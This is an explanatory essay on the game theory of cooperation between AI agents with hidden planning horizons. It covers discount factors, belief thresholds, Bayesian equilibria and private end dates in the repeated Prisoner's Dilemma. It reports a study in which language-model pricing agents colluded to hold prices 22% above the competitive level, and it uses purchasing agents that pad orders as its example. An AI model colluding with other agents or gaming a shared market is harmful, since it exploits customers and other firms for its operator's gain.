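# Coordination failures between AI agents whose planning horizons differ and are hidden

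## Planning horizons, private information and the game used in the examples

An AI agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it counts consequences when it chooses an action. Two agents that deal with each other repeatedly can fail to reach lasting cooperation that would benefit both, because neither knows the other's horizon. Game theorists have long known that self-interested players can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds if they care enough about the later ones. The textbook version of that result assumes that each player knows how much the other cares about later rounds, but agents from different firms usually don't know this about each other.

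Suppose two manufacturers buy the same scarce component from one supplier, and each uses an AI agent to place a weekly order. The supplier splits its stock in proportion to the orders. If both agents order what their factories need, both firms do well. If only one agent pads its order, its firm gets part of the other's share that week. If both pad, the shares are the same as before, but both firms have tied up money in deposits on parts that never arrive. One firm has told its agent to maximise this quarter's result, the other has told its agent to maximise the result over five years, and neither agent can see the other's instructions. The five-year agent would order honestly for years if the other agent did the same, but it cannot tell whether it faces a long-term partner or an agent that will pad as soon as it would gain by doing so. If it assumes the worst and pads from the first week,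 the other agent has good reason to pad too.

The instructions here are private information: facts that one agent knows and the other cannot observe.

### The forms a horizon takes

Game theory and machine learning both express a planning horizon most often as a discount factor, δ, the weight that an agent gives to a payoff one round later. It runs from 0 up to but not including 1. A payoff of 1 is worth δ if it comes next round, δ² if it comes the round after, and so on, so a steady income of 1 per round is worth

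1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ).

That sum, the effective horizon, is 10 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 100 rounds at δ = 0.99. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) used the formula to space out the agents' horizons in its grid-world experiments, from 2 steps at δ = 0.5 to roughly 500 at δ = 0.998.

An agent with δ = 0.9 still places about 35% of the total weight on rounds after round 10. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure of the horizon, the number of rounds that holds all but a small share of the weight. If that share is 5%, the horizon is 29 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 299 at δ = 0.99. A low δ can also reflect a risk that the relationship will end, rather than impatience. An agent that believes the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round should weigh the future just as an agent with δ = 0.9 does. *Hyperbolic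 Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) relies on this equivalence between discounting and a risk of termination.

A modest difference in δ can change an agent's choice. Samiei and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take 10 at once or head for a reward of 200 several steps away. At δ = 0.4 the later reward is worth 5.12, so the agent takes the 10. At δ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent pursues it. In their other example, one branch pays 10 at once, and the other pays 50 and then takes 50 away. Agents at δ = 0.2 and at δ = 0.8 both choose the 10, and only agents between those values go for the 50. An observer who sees an agent choose the 10 therefore can't tell whether it is very short-sighted or fairly patient.

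Planning programs have a lookahead depth, H, which is the number of future steps the agent simulates before it acts. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes planners of this sort, which consider only action sequences of a fixed length from the current state. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because with ten possible actions there are a thousand sequences of length three and a million of length six. Depth is separate from discounting. An agent with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 that simulates three steps cannot take into account a punishment that begins at the fourth, unless its estimate of the last simulated position's value includes what happens afterwards.

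An agent with a deadline does not care what happens after some time step m, a case that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes. The quarterly purchasing agent is close to this case. If it alone knows which order will be its last, it has a private deadline, which needs a different analysis from a steady discount factor.

With language-model agents the horizon may be no more than a line in the prompt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put pairs of such agents in a simulated market and wrote a discount factor into each one's instructions. Two agents with δ = 0.95 settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Two agents with δ = 0 settled at roughly the competitive level. There were only ten runs per condition, but the gap is wide and the two kinds of pair differed in nothing except the stated horizon. (The sellers' cooperation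 here is collusion at their customers' expense. Whether anyone should want two agents to cooperate is a separate matter from whether they can.)

Even without a number, a prompt can lead a model to favour later rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices between sooner and later rewards under present-oriented and future-oriented prompts. The reasoning models DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose the later options under future-oriented prompts.

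An assessor who has read an agent's prompt knows what horizon the operator asked for, but the agent may not act on it. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In the key cases they set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small open model they mainly studied, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order in which the options appeared. Of the 30 models they tested, only frontier models reached 95 to 100% correct, and the smaller Claude models among them did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. The researchers also found that a model's default time preference, when no deadline is given, varies with context.

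Planning horizons are different from the "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate.

### Where the differences come from and why they stay hidden

Some differences in horizon are deliberate. Keppo and colleagues treat the prompted horizon as a governance decision that a firm makes when it configures its agent, and a firm with a quarterly target will choose a different horizon from one with a five-year plan.

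Others are accidents of engineering. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has to pick a δ, and may do so for reasons unrelated to the business. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a value below 1 keeps the sum of future rewards finite and gives standard algorithms their convergence guarantees. The best value also depends on the training task. In the experiments of Samiei and colleagues, agents that gathered scattered items did best with effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps, while agents that had to reach a time-limited jackpot across several rooms did best at 128. Two teams that tune δ carefully on different tasks will ship agents with different horizons, without anyone having decided how patient the agents should be.

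Operating limits can also shorten an agent's planning horizon. A tight compute budget reduces the number of steps it can simulate. An agent whose session ends tonight may have nothing at stake tomorrow if it carries no memory or score into the next session. An operator who has rented an agent for ninety days has little reason to have it build a relationship whose benefits arrive in the second year.

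Ordinary financial discounting has little effect on planning horizons when agents interact often. A firm that discounts money at 10% a year and orders every week has a δ of about 0.998 per order, which gives an effective horizon of more than 500 orders. If an agent that interacts frequently is short-sighted, the cause is much more likely to be a target, a training setting or a session limit than the cost of capital.

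That calculation also shows why the length of a round matters. For cooperation, a horizon is measured in rounds, and a calendar period can contain many rounds or few. "This quarter" covers thirteen weekly orders, so the quarterly agent has some reason to care how its counterpart will respond next week. If the two firms ordered once a quarter, the same instruction would leave the agent with no future rounds to consider.

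An agent's counterpart generally sees none of this, partly by design. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, lets agents from different vendors delegate work to one another. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that the protocol treats agents as opaque, so that they can work together without revealing their internal memory or proprietary logic. An article on the site of the Agentic AI Foundation likewise says that A2A does not describe the tools a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. Firms have good commercial reasons to want this opacity. An agent's planning horizon is hidden too, along with its prompt, training settings and contract.

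The standard model of multi-agent learning, the Markov game, does not help much here. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it with separate actions and reward functions for each agent but one discount factor for all of them, so a researcher who starts from that definition assumes equal horizons. The review does list cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the field's open challenges, including the skill of working out whom to trust to reciprocate. In economics, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) called the literature on repeated games with differing discount factors "quite scant", especially where players do not know each other's discount factors.

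### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Maor and Solan's example is small enough to calculate by hand. In each round, both agents simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the two purchasing agents, cooperating means ordering what the factory needs and defecting means padding the order. In a single round, an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both agents reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

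Repetition changes the sum because an agent can make its later behaviour depend on what its partner does now. The bluntest way to do so is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner first defects, and defect ever after. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and both agents know each other's δ. An agent that cooperates throughout earns 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

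If it defects now, it earns 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, because its partner will never cooperate again and its own best reply is to defect as well. That is worth

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1−δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1−δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, and so

δ ≥ (4−3)/(4−1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the payoff from a successful defection minus the payoff from mutual defection. An agent that has cooperated up to round 50 faces the same comparison as it did in round 1, so if defection is not worthwhile at the start, it is not worthwhile later. The condition must hold for both agents, because each must prefer to keep cooperating.

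| δ | Effective horizon (rounds) | Value of cooperating throughout | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 4 | 4.33 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 103 |

A threshold of 1/3 is low. It corresponds to an effective horizon of 1.5 rounds and applies only to these payoffs. If a successful defection earned 10 points instead of 4, the threshold would be (10−3)/(10−1), or about 0.78. Keppo and colleagues derive the same ratio for two sellers, with profits in place of points, and show that the threshold rises as the sellers aim for a higher joint price, because undercutting then becomes more profitable.

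Under grim trigger, a single padded order, even a mistaken one, ends cooperation for good. This harshness makes the rule a useful benchmark. An agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so its partner can threaten nothing worse than endless mutual defection. If that threat doesn't keep an agent cooperating steadily, no milder one will. Milder threats sometimes work just as well. Maor and Solan note that tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, also deters defection in this game when δ is at least 1/3.

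### Infeasible cooperation and coordination failure

An agent with δ = 1/4 values cooperation throughout at 4 and immediate defection at 4.33, so it defects, and it would do so even if both agents knew everything about each other. A partner with δ = 0.99 cannot change this. This is infeasible cooperation, meaning that at least one of the agents would abandon cooperation even if both horizons were known. A different game, with other stakes or with payments between the firms, could help.

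In another case, both agents have δ = 1/2, but neither is sure of the other's horizon. Each values lasting cooperation at 6 and endless mutual defection at 2. Both pass the test, and if they knew that, they could cooperate from the first round. But an agent that cooperates in round one against a defector gets 0 instead of 1 and never recovers the point. If each agent thinks its partner is likely enough to have a short horizon, both defect and end up with 2. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for both agents than the cooperation their true horizons would have sustained.

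An agent's opening move does not always reveal whether it is patient, as Maor and Solan explain. The move would reveal this if each agent cooperated in round one when its δ is at least 1/3 and defected otherwise. But a patient agent that expects an impatient partner does better to defect in round one. An agent may also defect when it is certain that its partner is patient, because it suspects that the partner doubts whether *it* is patient.

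The two cases look identical in the logs, with both agents defecting round after round and earning 1 point each per round. But the remedies have little in common, so a designer who mistakes one case for the other will choose the wrong remedy, for example by building a disclosure scheme for an agent that was never going to cooperate.

The boundary between collusion and competition is also somewhat less sharp with real agents. When Keppo and colleagues paired a seller at δ = 0.95 with one at δ = 0, their condition ruled out sustained collusion, yet prices settled about 10% above the competitive level. Part of that increase needs no cooperation, because while one seller keeps its price high, even a seller that cares only about today's profit does best by pricing somewhat above the competitive level. The rest may come from language models following a stated horizon only loosely.

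A designer therefore has three questions to ask, and asking them in order saves work. The first is whether cooperation is feasible, which depends only on the payoffs and the true horizons. If it isn't, nothing the agents learn about each other will change that. The second is whether the agents believe cooperation is feasible. Each must assign a cooperating partner a probability at least as high as its belief threshold, the lowest probability at which it gains by cooperating first. The third is whether the agents' policies produce cooperation. A learned policy, the rule from observations to actions that training produced, need not match any calculated best response. Two purchasing agents trained with δ = 0.99, each with accurate information about the other, may still pad their orders every week because they learned to do so in training.

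## Calculating what agents must believe before they cooperate

An agent that can't see its partner's horizon has to decide in the first round whether to risk cooperating. Maor and Solan give a way to calculate that decision. In their model, each agent knows its own δ and assigns probabilities to the possible values of its partner's. The agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and each either plays grim trigger or defects in every round. An agent's first move shows which strategy it has chosen, so neither agent has anything more to learn after round one.

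### The gamble in the first round

Let p be the probability that an agent gives to its partner playing grim trigger. Suppose the agent plays grim trigger too. With probability p, both cooperate for good, which is worth 3/(1−δ). With probability 1−p, the partner defects, and the agent gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is therefore worth

p · 3/(1−δ) + (1−p) · δ/(1−δ).

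Now suppose the agent defects throughout. Against a cooperative partner it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. Against a defector it gets 1 in every round. Defecting is worth

p · [4 + δ/(1−δ)] + (1−p) · 1/(1−δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Moving the terms with p to the left and the terms with 1−p to the right gives

p · [3/(1−δ) − 4 − δ/(1−δ)] ≥ (1−p) · [1/(1−δ) − δ/(1−δ)].

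The left bracket simplifies to (3δ−1)/(1−δ) and the right bracket to 1, so

p · (3δ−1)/(1−δ) ≥ 1−p.

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and collecting the terms in p gives

p · (3δ−1) ≥ (1−p)(1−δ)

p · 2δ ≥ 1−δ

p ≥ (1−δ)/(2δ).

This is the belief threshold. The inequality before the multiplication weighs the agent's possible loss from cooperating against its possible gain. If its partner is a defector, the agent loses 1 point, once, by cooperating rather than defecting. If its partner cooperates, it gains (3δ−1)/(1−δ). The loss is the same for every agent, but the gain grows with δ, so patient agents can cooperate at a lower probability that their partner will too.

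| δ | Effective horizon (rounds) | Gain if the partner cooperates | Loss if the partner defects | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 | 3/2 (impossible) |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 1/18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 197 | 1 | 1/198 |

At δ = 1/4, the threshold is above 1, so no belief can meet it and cooperation is infeasible. At δ = 1/2, the agent needs a belief of at least 1/2.

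For an agent with an effective horizon of N rounds, the threshold is 1/(2(N−1)), which falls quickly as N grows. With these payoffs, an agent that looks a hundred rounds ahead should cooperate if it sees even about a half-percent chance that the other will cooperate. If an assessor finds two such agents defecting on each other, moderate doubt about horizons can't explain it. Either each is nearly certain that the other will defect, or the payoffs are less favorable to cooperation than these, or the agents aren't acting on this kind of calculation.

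### Other payoffs

Most real interactions won't have payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. For a game with two actions, the general formula in Maor and Solan then becomes

belief threshold = (1−δ)(P−S) / [(1−δ)(P−S) + R − (1−δ)T − δP].

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the numerator is 1−δ and the denominator is (1−δ) + 3 − 4(1−δ) − δ = 2δ, so the formula again gives (1−δ)/(2δ).

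S does not appear in the feasibility condition, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), but it does appear here. Suppose that an honest order, when the other firm pads, leaves the factory so short of parts that the line stops, and S falls from 0 to −10. Agents with δ of at least 1/3 could still sustain cooperation if they knew each other's horizons. But the threshold at δ = 1/2 rises from 50% to 92%, and at δ = 0.9 from under 6% to 39%. A designer who checks only whether cooperation is feasible will miss this, because the cost of being exploited once affects only whether cooperation starts. (It is also why small first stakes can help.)

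The formula applies only to agents that have already passed the feasibility test. If a successful defection yields 10 instead of 4, cooperation requires δ of at least about 0.78, so an agent with δ = 1/2 should never cooperate. For this agent the formula gives −0.25, which would wrongly imply that any belief is enough to justify cooperation.

### Why beliefs about beliefs matter

p is the probability that the partner cooperates, which can differ from the probability that the partner is patient, because even a patient partner may have doubts of its own. So an agent has to consider what its partner believes about it, which depends on what the partner thinks the first agent believes, and so on without end.

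Maor and Solan replaced this infinite list with three conditions. Let K₁ be the set of cases in which agent 1 plays grim trigger, and K₂ the same for agent 2. Outside these sets, the agents always defect. Such a pair of rules is a Bayesian equilibrium if neither agent, given its beliefs, expects to do better by changing its own rule. That holds exactly when, for each agent i and its partner j:

- (a) Agent i cooperates only if its own horizon is long enough: δᵢ ≥ 1/3 everywhere in Kᵢ.
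- (b) Whenever agent i cooperates, it thinks its partner sufficiently likely to cooperate: Pᵢ(Kⱼ) ≥ (1−δᵢ)/(2δᵢ) everywhere in Kᵢ.
- (c) Whenever agent i defects, it does not think its partner more likely to cooperate than that: Pᵢ(Kⱼ) ≤ (1−δᵢ)/(2δᵢ) everywhere outside Kᵢ.

Condition (c) rules out an agent that defects even when it is confident that its partner is cooperative, since that agent would do better by cooperating. The infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs remains, because the test for K₁ contains K₂ and vice versa.

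Two empty sets always pass the test, because if no one ever cooperates, each agent is right to expect defection and to defect. The theorem therefore identifies when cooperation can start but does not imply that it will.

A designer can find the largest possible sets by elimination. The designer starts with a list of every type of agent whose δ is at least 1/3, calculates the probability each type assigns to its partner being on the list, and removes every type for which that probability is below its threshold. The removals make the remaining types' partners less likely to cooperate, so the designer repeats the test until it removes no more types. Maor and Solan prove that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the remaining types can cooperate in equilibrium, and that no larger group can.

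Maor and Solan describe the result in terms of common belief, an idea from Monderer and Samet (1989), *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief when both agents give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to that being the case, and so on through every level. Maor and Solan replace the single p with a separate threshold for each agent. An agent can cooperate if it believes, at its own threshold, that it is common belief that both horizons are long enough.

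The beliefs in these conditions don't have to be true. If 80% of agents are patient but every agent believes only 20% are, the elimination has to use 20%. The true share then determines how much cooperation the false belief has prevented.

### A population in which no one cooperates

Suppose a marketplace pairs agents at random, and 45% of them have δ = 1/2 while 55% have δ = 1/4. Every agent knows these shares, but none can tell which kind it has met.

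The agents with δ = 1/4 drop out at once. An agent with δ = 1/2 cooperates only if there is at least a 50% chance that its partner will too. Even if every other agent with δ = 1/2 cooperates, that chance is only 45%, so these agents also drop out, leaving no cooperators.

In about 20% of pairs (0.45 × 0.45), both partners have δ = 1/2. If they could see each other's δ, they could cooperate from the first round and each get 3 a round. Instead they defect and each get 1, which is a coordination failure. In the other 80% of pairs, at least one partner is too short-sighted, so cooperation would be infeasible even if δ were visible.

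If all the other δ = 1/2 agents cooperated, an agent with δ = 1/2 would expect a total of 3.25 from cooperating and 3.35 from defecting. Each agent therefore has a reason to defect, though it gains only 0.1, and when they all defect, each ends up with 2. They would do much better if they all cooperated, even though some partners would exploit them in the first round.

A small change in the population can therefore have a large effect. If the share of δ = 1/2 agents rises from 45% to 50%, they can all cooperate with each other, and if they do, a quarter of all pairs cooperate. Cooperation also becomes possible if the share stays at 45% and their δ rises to 0.53, because the threshold then falls to about 44%. An operator who lengthened these agents' horizons gradually would see no benefit until the threshold fell to 45%. Even then, the agents might not cooperate, because universal defection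 remains an equilibrium.

This result applies to cooperation that begins in the first round. Maor and Solan give another example, in which a patient agent signals with its first move and cooperation begins in the second round.

### Several equilibria, and patient agents that stay out

Sometimes more than one group of agents could cooperate. In Example 5.1 of Maor and Solan, each agent's δ is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability, independently of its partner's. If all agents with δ = 1/2 or δ = 3/4 cooperate, each faces a cooperative partner with probability 2/3. This is enough for both types, since agents with δ = 1/2 need a probability of 1/2 and those with δ = 3/4 need 1/6. But the agents with δ = 3/4 can also cooperate alone. The probability of a cooperative partner is then 1/3, which is still enough for them. It is too low for the agents with δ = 1/2, so they do better by not cooperating.

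The table gives the total discounted payoff that each kind of agent expects in the three equilibria.

| Who cooperates | Pairs that cooperate | Payoff at δ = 1/4 | Payoff at δ = 1/2 | Payoff at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0% | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Only δ = 3/4 | 11% | 2.33 | 3 | 6 |
| δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4 | 44% | 3.33 | 4.33 | 9 |

Every kind of agent does best in the last row, including the impatient ones, which have more partners to exploit once. But each row is stable once the agents expect it. This creates a selection problem, because the agents need to settle on the same equilibrium but cannot infer which one from their horizons or their beliefs about each other's horizons. Maor and Solan suggest that the agents communicate before play or use a mediator.

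Agents from different vendors may well have settled on different answers. Suppose one vendor's agents are used to the last row and another's to the middle row. An agent with δ = 1/2 from the first vendor cooperates with the second vendor's agents, but only a third of them cooperate back. Although it judged their patience correctly, it mispredicted what they would do, so it earns 2.67 on average instead of the 3 it would have earned by defecting.

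More optimistic beliefs can remove one of these equilibria. In a variant of the example, each agent believes that its partner is at least as patient as itself, and an agent with δ = 1/2 believes that its partner has δ = 3/4 with probability 2/3. If only the δ = 3/4 agents cooperated, the δ = 1/2 agent would want to cooperate too, which violates condition (c). In the only remaining cooperative equilibrium, both kinds cooperate.

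Beliefs can also lead the agents that would gain the most from cooperation to defect. In Example 5.3, an agent with δ = 3/4 is certain that its partner has δ = 1/4, an agent with δ = 1/4 is certain that its partner has δ = 3/4, and an agent with δ = 1/2 is certain that its partner also has δ = 1/2. The most patient agent defects because it expects its partner never to cooperate. Only the agents with δ = 1/2 can cooperate.

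Defecting is a coordination failure only if the agents' beliefs are false. If the marketplace does pair the most patient agents with the least patient, defecting is the correct response and they lose nothing by it. But if two agents with δ = 3/4 meet, each wrongly certain that the other is impatient, each gets a total payoff of 4 when it could have had 12. Making these agents more patient wouldn't help, because an agent that assigns zero probability to having a cooperative partner will defect at any δ.

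### How a small uncertainty spreads

So far the agents have known little about each other. Example 5.5 shows that the problem can persist even as their information improves.

Maor (2010), a master's thesis with the same title as the later joint paper, considers a simpler case in which each agent thinks its partner's δ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Agents below 1/3 never cooperate, so at most two thirds of partners will. A 2/3 probability of a cooperative partner is enough only for agents with δ of at least 3/7. If only those agents cooperate, the probability falls to 4/7, which is enough only for agents with δ of at least 7/15. The cut-off keeps rising, to 15/31 and then 31/63, and approaches 1/2. It goes no higher because half of all agents have δ of at least 1/2, and none of them needs more than a 1/2 probability of a cooperative partner. Cooperation takes place in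 a quarter of pairs, although it is feasible in four ninths.

In Example 5.5 the agents know far more. Each believes its partner's δ is within a small error ε of its own, with every value in that range equally likely. An agent would hold this kind of belief if it estimated its partner's δ by starting from its own and allowing for a little variation. Here ε is 0.01.

An agent with δ just above 1/3 could sustain cooperation, but its threshold is close to 1, so it must be almost certain that its partner will cooperate. Nearly half of the range it considers possible for its partner's δ lies below 1/3, where agents always defect, so it is not certain enough and defects. With ε = 0.01, the same reasoning rules out cooperation by every agent with δ below about 0.343.

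An agent just above 0.343 is now in the same position. Its partner is about as likely to be below 0.343, and so to defect, as above it. The agent needs to be about 96% sure that its partner will cooperate, but it can be little more than 50% sure, so it also defects. The cut-off rises to 0.351, then to 0.359, and has passed 0.40 after ten steps.

Each step is shorter than the last, because the threshold falls as δ rises. But the steps don't stop while the agent at the cut-off needs more than even odds, since even odds are all it ever has. They stop only where

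(1−δ)/(2δ) = 1/2, that is, δ = 1/2.

The agents' error, ε, does not appear in this equation. If ε is 0.001 instead of 0.01, each step is about a tenth as long, but there are about ten times as many, so they end at the same cut-off. The cut-off could be 1/3 if the agents knew each other's δ exactly, but it is 1/2 with any small error of this kind. Maor and Solan note that the result holds for any smooth and symmetric spread of belief around an agent's own δ.

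Suppose two agents, A and B, both have δ = 0.45, with ε = 0.01. A is certain that B's δ is at least 0.44, which is above 1/3. A is also certain that B is certain that A's δ is at least 0.43. The same holds with the roles reversed. The lower bound falls by 0.01 with each further level of belief and stays above 1/3 for eleven levels. Both agents defect, even though lasting cooperation would be worth 5.45 to each and lasting defection is worth 1.82.

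Real agents seem unlikely to follow an argument through so many levels, but cooperation might still break down even if none of them does. In a population that adapts, the agents nearest to 1/3 would lose by cooperating and stop. Their neighbours would then find cooperation unprofitable too, and the change could spread. This is a conjecture, since the example concerns equilibrium and not learning.

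Maor's thesis also considers agents that don't change their behaviour for a small gain. Their cut-off is lower, but it still doesn't depend on the error. If agents ignore gains of up to 0.1 points in total, the cut-off is about 0.47.

### Near-common belief

Good information about a partner can still support cooperation if it is common knowledge between the agents. In Example 5.5 each agent has its own private range, centred on its own δ. Suppose instead that both agents read the same public statement that both discount factors lie between 0.44 and 0.46, and that each knows the other has read and believes it. This range is as wide as the private ones, but both agents now know that both discount factors are above 1/3, know that the other knows this, and so on at every further level. They can cooperate because at no level does either agent have to consider a partner that would defect.

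Common knowledge that complete is rare, so it matters whether something close to it is enough. Maor studies agents that each have one of two discount factors and receive a signal about their partner's. The same structure can be applied to the marketplace where 45% of agents have δ = 1/2, with each agent receiving a signal, "long" or "short", about its partner. Both signals are right in 99% of pairs, and the other 1% is split equally among the three cases where one or both are wrong. Agents with δ = 1/2 cooperate if they receive "long" and defect if they receive "short".

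An agent with δ = 1/2 needs at least a 50% chance that its partner also has δ = 1/2 and has received "long" before it will cooperate. If the agent itself receives "long", that chance is about 99%, so it should cooperate. If it receives "short", the chance is about 0.3%, so it should defect. The rule is an equilibrium. Pairs of agents with δ = 1/2 cooperate 99% of the time, whereas without signals they never cooperated from the start.

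Maor and Solan apply a general result by Monderer and Samet to discount factors. Suppose there are finitely many possible discount factors and, in all but a small share of cases, the true ones are common p-belief with p close to 1. Then there is a pair of strategies that nearly always matches what the agents would do with complete information, and no agent could gain much by departing from it. Maor and Solan show that grim trigger can provide such strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the discount factors are common 99%-belief in at least 95% of cases, agents that could have cooperated fail to do so in less than 5% of cases, and with the payoffs of the example, no agent could gain more than 0.02 points by changing its behaviour.

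The two results are consistent because they measure the quality of information differently. In Example 5.5, every agent is slightly unsure in every case, and an agent at the edge of any group thinks its partner is equally likely to be inside or outside it. So it is never common p-belief, for any p above one half, that both agents are above some cut-off. In the signal example, an agent is occasionally quite wrong about its partner but nearly always right that they both see the situation in the same way, and this agreement matters more for starting cooperation than a precise private estimate.

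### Where the calculation stops applying

The theorem covers two agents. For more than two, Maor found conditions that are sufficient for cooperation but not necessary. To cooperate, an agent must then think it likely that *all* the others will, which is a much harder condition to meet. If nine partners are each 90% likely to cooperate, independently of one another, the chance that all nine do is only 39%.

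The calculation also assumes that each agent sees exactly what its partner did. A purchasing agent that sees only its own share of the stock might mistake a bad delivery for a padded order by its partner and permanently stop cooperating. This would reduce the expected gain from cooperating, so the belief an agent needs before it cooperates would be higher than the table of thresholds shows.

The test covers only grim trigger, so a population that fails it might still cooperate by other means. Other strategies may support more cooperation, as the signalling example shows, and Maor and Solan cite work by Chassang and Takahashi which found that grim trigger isn't the most robust way to sustain cooperation under uncertainty.

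A third action can upset the result. Maor and Solan add one that pays 6 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, and let agents believe that any δ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Cooperation now requires δ of at least 3/5, which 40% of agents have, and none of them needs more than a 1/3 probability that the other agent will cooperate. Conditions (a) and (b) hold, but an impatient agent would now play the new action in the first round instead of defecting, because a 40% chance of gaining 2 points outweighs a 60% chance of losing 1. That breaks the equilibrium, and no smaller group of cooperators can restore it. Cooperation might survive if impatient agents used the third action openly, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. A purchasing agent that can choose any order size has far more than three actions.

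Finally, the basic model assumes that an agent knows its own δ. A language model's behaviour may follow its stated horizon only loosely, so even its operator may not know its δ. Maor extends the model to this case by averaging the gain from cooperation over the possible values of δ. An agent that is equally likely to have δ = 1/4 or δ = 3/4 has a belief threshold of 30%. Putting its average δ of 1/2 into the formula would give 50%, which overstates the confidence it needs because the large gain at 3/4 outweighs the small loss at 1/4.

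## Handling end dates that each agent knows only for itself

An agent with a steady discount factor faces the same choice in round 50 as in round 1, but an agent with a deadline has fewer future rounds to protect as each one passes. Suppose the two purchasing agents work under contracts that both end with the thirteenth weekly order. Each agent knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Standard game theory then predicts that both will pad their orders from the first week, however much they care about later weeks.

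### How a known last round undoes cooperation

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts at the end and works back. In week 13, each agent pads because its partner has no later order in which to retaliate. In week 12, each agent knows that both will pad in week 13 whatever happens now. Ordering honestly would not change that, so both pad in week 12 as well. The same argument applies to week 11 and every week before it. Each agent earns 13 points over the contract, instead of the 39 it would have earned if both had ordered honestly.

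The appendix of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a formal proof for a game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give another agent a benefit. In the last round, giving is worth −c to the donor and withholding is worth 0, so the donor withholds. In any earlier round, if every agent will withhold from the next round on, the donor's later earnings don't depend on what it does now, so it again compares −c with 0 and withholds.

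A longer contract only adds steps to the argument, but doubt about which round is last can stop it. The argument works only if both agents recognise the last round as the last and each is sure that the other does too.

### Private end dates

In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studied agents that each know their own last round but not their partner's. In each round, an agent can give up c points to give its partner b points, where b is larger than c. After every round, each agent has a chance q of staying for another, and the interaction ends as soon as either agent leaves. Future rounds are not discounted in any other way. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier examples, except that those examples also give each agent one point per round whatever happens.

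Suppose first that the two end dates are independent. Both agents use a simple trigger strategy: cooperate as long as nobody has defected, but defect in one's own last round. Salmi proves that this is an equilibrium exactly when

q² ≥ c/b.

The hard case is an agent's second-to-last round. Suppose it is week 12 and agent A will place its last order in week 13. A will pad that last order regardless, but it has a reason to order honestly in week 12 because B doesn't know that A is about to leave. If A orders honestly, B will expect cooperation to continue and will order honestly in week 13, unless that is also B's last order. If B knew A's end date, backward induction would lead A to start padding in week 12.

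By ordering honestly, A therefore gives up c now and gains b next week if B is still present and not in its own last round. This requires B to stay for both week 13 and week 14, which has probability q². Cooperating is worthwhile for A if q²b is at least c. If it is worthwhile in the second-to-last round, it is also worthwhile in earlier rounds, because A then has more future benefits to protect.

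With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be at least 0.577. At q = 0.9 the condition holds easily, because the honest order uses 1 point and returns 2.43 points on average.

The threshold for q² is 1/3, the same as the threshold for δ in the original game. That is because q² is the chance that both agents stay for another round, and it would serve as the discount factor if neither agent knew its own date. As Salmi points out, telling each agent its own date leaves the condition for cooperation unchanged, while telling both agents both dates would destroy cooperation altogether. (The two conditions match exactly only if defecting gains an agent the same amount whether or not its partner cooperates, as it does here.)

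Salmi gives both agents the same q. If their q values differed, each agent's condition for cooperating would depend on its partner's q, because the agent already knows its own end date. In a mixed pair, the agent that will stay longer would have the weaker reason to cooperate, because its partner may soon be gone.

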